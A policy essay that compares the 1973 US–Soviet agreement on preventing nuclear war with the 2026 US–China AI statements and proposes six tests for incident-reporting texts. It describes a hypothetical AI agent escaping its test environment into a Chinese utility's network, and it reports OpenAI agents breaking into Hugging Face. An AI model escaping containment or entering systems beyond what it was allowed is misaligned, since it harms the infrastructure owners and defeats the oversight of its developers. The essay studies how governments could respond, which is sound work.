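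Trump told the APEC summit that superintelligence was "almost completely good" but that "we have to watch it". He also said the United States opposed any globalist regulation that would control or stifle the technology, which leaves little to negotiate in the dialogue beyond exchanging information.

Trump was due to meet Xi next in December at the Group of 20 summit, which he was hosting at his golf club near Miami. The trade truce was to run until 10 January 2027. A new Congress would take office before then, after heavy Republican losses in the midterm elections. William Yang, an analyst at the International Crisis Group, expected Democrats to press the administration for tighter controls on AI chips.

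## What the record of 1972–73 implies for US–China statements on AI

Weeks before he died, Kissinger wrote *The Path to AI Arms Control* with Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist (Kissinger and Allison, 2023). The article, published in October 2023, urged Biden and Xi to hold a private conversation about the dangers of AI, perhaps around their coming summit near San Francisco. Its Cold War precedents were an informal understanding that neither superpower would interfere with the other's surveillance, the ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, the treaties on missiles and missile defences, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It mentioned neither the Basic Principles nor the 1973 Agreement, although Kissinger had negotiated both. The omission fits his verdict on the 1973 Agreement in his memoirs, though he may also have preferred treaties that readers would recognise.

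### What analysts take from the Cold War

Kissinger and Allison argue mainly that two governments can race each other and still share some interests. Washington and Moscow each had reason to fear that the other might lose control of a warhead, so they told each other how they guarded their arsenals. The American and Chinese presidents could start the same way, each explaining how he judges the risks of AI and keeps his country's companies from exporting those risks. Scientists from both countries, acting outside government, would prepare the next discussion.

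The Strategist's *AI, arms control and the new cold war*, an Australian reply to the article, doubted that Washington could persuade Beijing to help build controls on AI while imposing export controls on China. Kissinger faced the same difficulty in 1973, when he asked Brezhnev for restraint in the Middle East while working to push the Soviets out of Egypt.

Most other writers who look to the Cold War also pick agreements with numbers or procedures. The National Interest's *Can the U.S. and China Cooperate on AI?* finds grounds for optimism in the 1972 Moscow summit, citing the ABM Treaty and the SALT accord. In October 2026 Senator Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed a secure line to Beijing modelled on the Washington–Moscow hotline, according to IANS's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China* (2026).

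War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) treats the incident channel as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other without limiting what they build. The model is the 1963 hotline, which eventually led to the risk reduction centres of 1987. Washington and Moscow extended the centres' work to cyber crises in 2013, and Obama used the line in October 2016 to warn Putin about interference in the American election. The article concedes that governments can easily abandon such measures, as Russia did in 2023 when it stopped sharing information about its forces under Europe's Vienna Document. But a rival's sudden departure from shared expectations may be an early warning of worse. The warning helps only if analysts read it correctly, and in October 1973 American analysts saw the Soviet evacuation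 flights and explained them away.

The 1987 centres operate around the clock and send short messages in fixed formats. Sara Al-Sayed of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, thinks that copying these formats would push the US and Chinese governments to consider technical and organisational questions (*Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, 2026). But she objects that the centres pass on what governments know about their own weapons, whereas private companies hold the facts about advanced AI. She argues that the model is pointless unless governments regulate those companies.

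McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, a paper for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, borrows the idea of graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, in which one power takes a voluntary step and persists with it to persuade the others to reciprocate. McNamara thinks the European Union is the most likely to go first because it puts less weight on military advantage. An advantage of this method is that it doesn't require the powers to agree on a joint text.

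Chinese specialists have contributed mostly through unofficial dialogues. In September 2026, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), American and Chinese members of one such dialogue warned that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network or launched a military cyber operation, Washington or Beijing might have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*, they proposed putting nuclear systems off limits, requiring human control over consequential cyberattacks, and setting up a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI. Because these proposals address particular acts, they are much closer in spirit to the Incidents at Sea Agreement than to the Basic Principles.

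Some Chinese military researchers fear that American AI could find China's nuclear missiles in a crisis and make a first strike look feasible. Others, at the Academy of Military Sciences, argue that AI could speed up American nuclear decisions and leave rivals less time to react. Both views appear in a *New York Times* report based on more than 100 Chinese studies, as summarised by the Bulgarian news site Actualno.

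The 1973 Agreement plays little part in these analyses. The six tests below, and the judgment of how the AI statements measure up to them, come from the record of 1972–73 rather than from the analysts.

### Six tests from October 1973

Each test corresponds to something that went wrong in the October war.

The consultation clause had no clearly defined trigger. Moscow could therefore keep quiet about the coming attack. If the clause had specified an event, such as learning that an ally was about to start a war, that silence would have been a plain breach. (Moscow would probably have refused to sign such a clause, which would also have told Washington something.)

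The clause also did not assign anyone to warn the other side or set a deadline for the warning. So Dobrynin could learn of the alert from the radio, and Nixon could explain it to Brezhnev two days late, without the United States clearly violating the text.

Egypt, Syria and Israel did most of what alarmed the superpowers, and neither accord settled how far a government is responsible for the actions of a country it arms. Kissinger could let Israel keep fighting after a ceasefire he had just negotiated, and Brezhnev could later say that Angola was not his country.

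The best example of why a single agreed text matters is a case that lacked one. Brezhnev and Kissinger reached an oral understanding in Moscow about acting jointly, and within three days their governments disagreed about what it committed them to. The 1973 Agreement, by contrast, had English and Russian versions of equal authority. Having an agreed text is an easier test to pass than the others and proves less, because the two sides also agreed on the words "peaceful coexistence" in 1972 and meant different things by them.

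Finally, no body reviewed anyone's conduct under the accords, as the yearly naval meetings did for incidents at sea.

Declaratory accords do badly on the six tests, as expected, because a text that passed all six would be an operational agreement. The tests measure only whether officials could have used the text in an emergency.

| Test | 1973 Agreement | September 2026 statements | November 2026 accounts of Shenzhen |
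|---|---|---|---|
| Defined trigger | Partly: an apparent "risk of a nuclear conflict", which each side judges for itself | No: "incident" has no definition | Partly: the start of a "major" military operation, with no definition of "major" |
| Named person who must warn | No | No | No duty to warn |
| Time limit | No: "immediately", with no number of hours | No: only a date for the next exchange | No |
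| Rule for third parties' acts | Partly: covers disputes between other countries, but not responsibility for allies | None published, including for companies | No |
| One agreed text in both languages | Yes | No: two statements with different terms | No: one official's interview and one readout |
| Body that reviews conduct | No | Possibly the dialogue, if the governments give it that job | No |

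The 1973 Agreement failed its first serious trial, but it still does better on these tests than the AI statements do. The comparison is a little unfair to the September statements, which promise a working line and regular meetings that officials could turn into the missing procedures. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that American negotiators had also proposed something narrower, an alert system for AI incidents that count as national security threats. That threshold is vague, but the published statements set no threshold.

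### An AI agent in a power company's network

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks without supervision. The agent gets out of its test environment and into the computers of a Chinese provincial electricity company.

In the first hour, neither government knows what has happened. The Chinese engineers may well notice before the Americans do, and they see someone issuing commands from servers in the United States. An American intelligence operation could look much the same. The company that runs the agent may take days to work out what happened. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, between July 11 and 13, 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI concluded on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its later technical report.

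Now suppose the company finds the problem sooner, after three hours. It would still have no federal duty to tell Washington, because no US federal law or regulation requires developers to report safety incidents, according to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a Slovenian newspaper article on the channel. The White House accord on super intelligence commits companies to identify and fix safety problems, but it sets no deadlines and does not require them to notify regulators. The Super Intelligence Force, a separate group that Trump created, is working on reporting procedures but has no regulatory powers.

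If Washington and Beijing had signed the 1973 Agreement, they would have no duty to consult at this point, because an intruder in an electricity company's computers does not by itself suggest nuclear war. If the same network served a missile base, Beijing could say that a nuclear risk had appeared, and both governments would have to consult immediately. Al-Sayed worries about this kind of intrusion, one that reaches systems connected to nuclear command. So the duty would begin only when the danger was already serious, and Washington would start consulting without knowing whether Beijing's suspicions were justified.

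The September statements allow either government to use the incident channel, assuming it is working by then, but require neither to do so. Washington could wait for the company to finish its investigation without breaking any promise. In November Bessent described the channel as a way for either side to warn the other "promptly", according to a paraphrase in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. No published text turns that description into a deadline. If Beijing called first, an American official could truthfully say that he knew nothing about the incident. LaRoche had this situation in mind in the remarks The Straits Times quoted.

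The Shenzhen understanding concerns military decisions, so it would not apply to a company's test. It might matter later if Chinese commanders considered retaliating, but a person would almost certainly make that decision anyway. Xi's phrase about keeping AI under human control fits the event much better, since the agent has escaped control. War on the Rocks notes that China's September readout already contained similar words. Xi's phrase would give Beijing grounds for complaint, but it doesn't specify what anyone should do.

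The difficulties would be different if a Chinese company's agent got into an American port's computers. Beijing has more power than Washington to make a company explain what happened. According to Delo, however, China divides oversight of AI among its cyberspace regulator, its industry and science ministries, its planning commission and other agencies. Many of the people with the most technical knowledge work at private institutes that cannot demand a company's internal logs. An American caller might reach an official who had the authority to find out what happened but didn't know whom to ask. The American side would also be angrier than usual, after years of Chinese hacking that Beijing has always denied.

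A text that passed the tests might require a duty officer in each capital to alert the other within two hours of learning that an AI system from his country had entered the other's infrastructure. He would report which network it had entered and whether anyone had stopped it, without admitting fault. As Al-Sayed points out, each country would need a law requiring companies to tell the duty officer first. The two-hour figure is arbitrary, and an attacking government could use the same message to blame a runaway program. Company logs handed over the next day would be some check on that, though a government determined to lie could forge them.

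Crisis communication also requires each side to take the other's calls. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart.

### Where the analogy fails

In 1973 the two governments owned the weapons they were worried about, whereas private companies lead the development of AI and compete hard with one another. Kissinger and Allison put this difference first. Al Bayan, an Emirati newspaper summarising an analysis in *The National Interest*, reports that private firms developed more than 90 per cent of the leading models of 2025. Arms Control Today's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* argues that these firms can change global security faster than states and international organisations can write rules.

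The analogy with 1973 still applies even though governments do not directly control AI companies. The superpowers did not control Sadat or Meir either, and those two leaders did more than Brezhnev or Nixon to bring on the crisis. Like the superpowers with their clients, governments will have to answer for things that companies do without their orders. But a government has legal jurisdiction over a company and can fine it, inspect it or shut it down, whereas Nixon had no such power over Israel. AI should therefore be the easier case in this respect, provided that governments are willing to use their powers.

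The speed of change in AI is a harder problem. Arms control took decades, and Kissinger and Allison thought AI was moving too fast for lengthy negotiations. If officials agreed on a definition of "incident" in 2026, it could miss new kinds of incident by 2028. This is an argument for broad wording, because vague phrases do not go out of date. Another option is to revise the rules regularly, as the delegations to the naval agreement did when they met after a year and extended it to merchant ships. But regular revision needs a standing body, which the AI statements lack.

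AI has no equivalent of a nuclear explosion, an event nobody could mistake or overlook. Nixon and Brezhnev disagreed about nearly everything in the Middle East but knew exactly what they were trying to avoid. Satellites also let them see airlifts and ships. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* observes that an opponent can detect the signatures of missiles and warheads, but that it is harder to count algorithms or work out everything that one can do. McNamara notes that governments can track the chips companies use to train models, much as they track uranium, which would reveal large training efforts. Tracking chips would not reveal what a finished agent was doing inside somebody's network. Al-Sayed writes that some of the breaches of 2026 came to light only months afterwards.

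An AI emergency could take an unexpected form. War on the Rocks reports that in the spring of 2026, during American operations against Iran, a faulty intelligence report written by AI almost led to war between the United States and China. Al Bayan describes what seems to be the same episode but dates it to 26 September. In its account, the report wrongly identified a Chinese ship as carrying material for a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces prepared to intercept the ship before senior officials discovered the mistake. The episode involved no escaped agent or hacking, so most definitions of an "AI incident" would leave it out, and Beijing would have had no reason to call.

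The balance of power is also different. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How to manage and de-risk an emerging Cold War II with China* (2024) notes that the arms agreements of the early 1970s codified parity, and argues that American and Chinese nuclear doctrines are incompatible. China has about 620 warheads, according to an estimate cited by Actualno, while the United States and Russia each have roughly 1,800 deployed. Washington believes it leads in AI and intends to stay ahead. The Soviet leaders of 1972 were willing to accept American language about restraint in exchange for a signature that recognised them as equals. Trump's officials can offer Beijing less recognition of that kind, apart from the standing that comes with a two-power dialogue.

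### The case for broad statements

For the moment the alternative to a broad statement is probably no agreement at all. Jeremie Harris, co-founder of Gladstone AI, which assessed catastrophic AI risk for the US government, told the podcast host Liron Shapira in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that a treaty is a non-starter because the Senate would have to ratify it, and that nobody has the technology to verify confidently that China had stopped. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, argues that a return to superpower-style treaties is unlikely to work with three nuclear "peers". It is more optimistic about AI, where shared concern has already brought modest progress outside formal arms control.

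Statements also give officials permission to talk. An official in Beijing who wants to compare safety tests with Americans is much safer if Xi has publicly endorsed a dialogue. The presidents agreed on talks at Woodside, and their officials met six months later, but only once. For the sentence on nuclear decisions agreed at Lima, unofficial talks came first. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* credits five years of discussions between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University with laying the groundwork. According to Actualno's summary, no official talks on the matter followed.

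*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues for regular talks between Washington and Beijing. The experience of October 1973 supports this. When the war began, Kissinger and Dobrynin had been dealing with each other since 1969, and either could reach the other at any hour. But their contact started three years before the first pledge, so it is good evidence for regular meetings and weak evidence for declarations.

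A pledge that was easy to make can still be useful to a government with a specific worry. If Chinese researchers fear that AI is speeding up American nuclear decisions, the Lima sentence gives Chinese diplomats agreed language for asking how much time an American president would have to decide, and whose analysis the decision would rest on. Washington might refuse to answer, but it would find it hard to call the question improper.

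The 1973 Agreement lost Nixon some of his allies' trust. The AI statements are unlikely to do the same, because they are public, or at least Bessent's interview was, and they do not change American guarantees to allies.

### The case against

Leaders tend to oversell what they have signed, as Nixon did in 1972, and Bessent may have begun to do the same with the Shenzhen understanding. If a Chinese drone swarm picks its own targets in a future clash, members of Congress will say that Xi broke his promise to Trump, and Beijing will say, accurately, that its readout contained no such promise. Trump has not promised anything like Nixon's "landmark", though, and his talk of winning keeps expectations low.

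Other critics expect Beijing to exploit whatever it signs. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, argues that China benefits abroad from treaties that other countries enforce as law while it protects its own markets, and that it uses every tool of state power to secure the same asymmetry in technology. This is a serious argument against an agreement that limited American laboratories and relied on China to limit its own. It is less persuasive against the statements so far, because they limit nobody. They have not won Beijing any leniency either, since Washington tightened its chip rules three days before the Shenzhen meeting. The Soviet Union also gained little from the accords of 1972 and 1973. But once both sides accept that AI agents sometimes break into systems by themselves, a government could pass off a deliberate intrusion as an accident, and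 a vaguer duty to explain would make this easier.

The disputes over violations are a harder objection to answer. Washington accused Moscow of violating the Basic Principles over Angola and Afghanistan, and each time Moscow had an interpretation of the text that excused its actions. The phrase "always under human control" is at least as open to interpretation. An American official could apply it to Chinese weapons, and a Chinese official could apply it to OpenAI. Defenders of broad statements can fairly reply that rivals also accuse each other of breaking precise agreements, as Washington and Moscow did over the INF Treaty's exact limits, though in that case both governments knew what the dispute was about.

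War on the Rocks also warns that negotiating such measures could become an end in itself and crowd out narrower work with a clearer military benefit. Some of this may have happened already, since American and Chinese officials have spent three years agreeing to talk about AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has said that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", according to Stan. Exchanging a duty officer's telephone number and agreeing on a form for reporting an escaped AI agent would be far from global governance, and the two governments could probably settle both without another summit.
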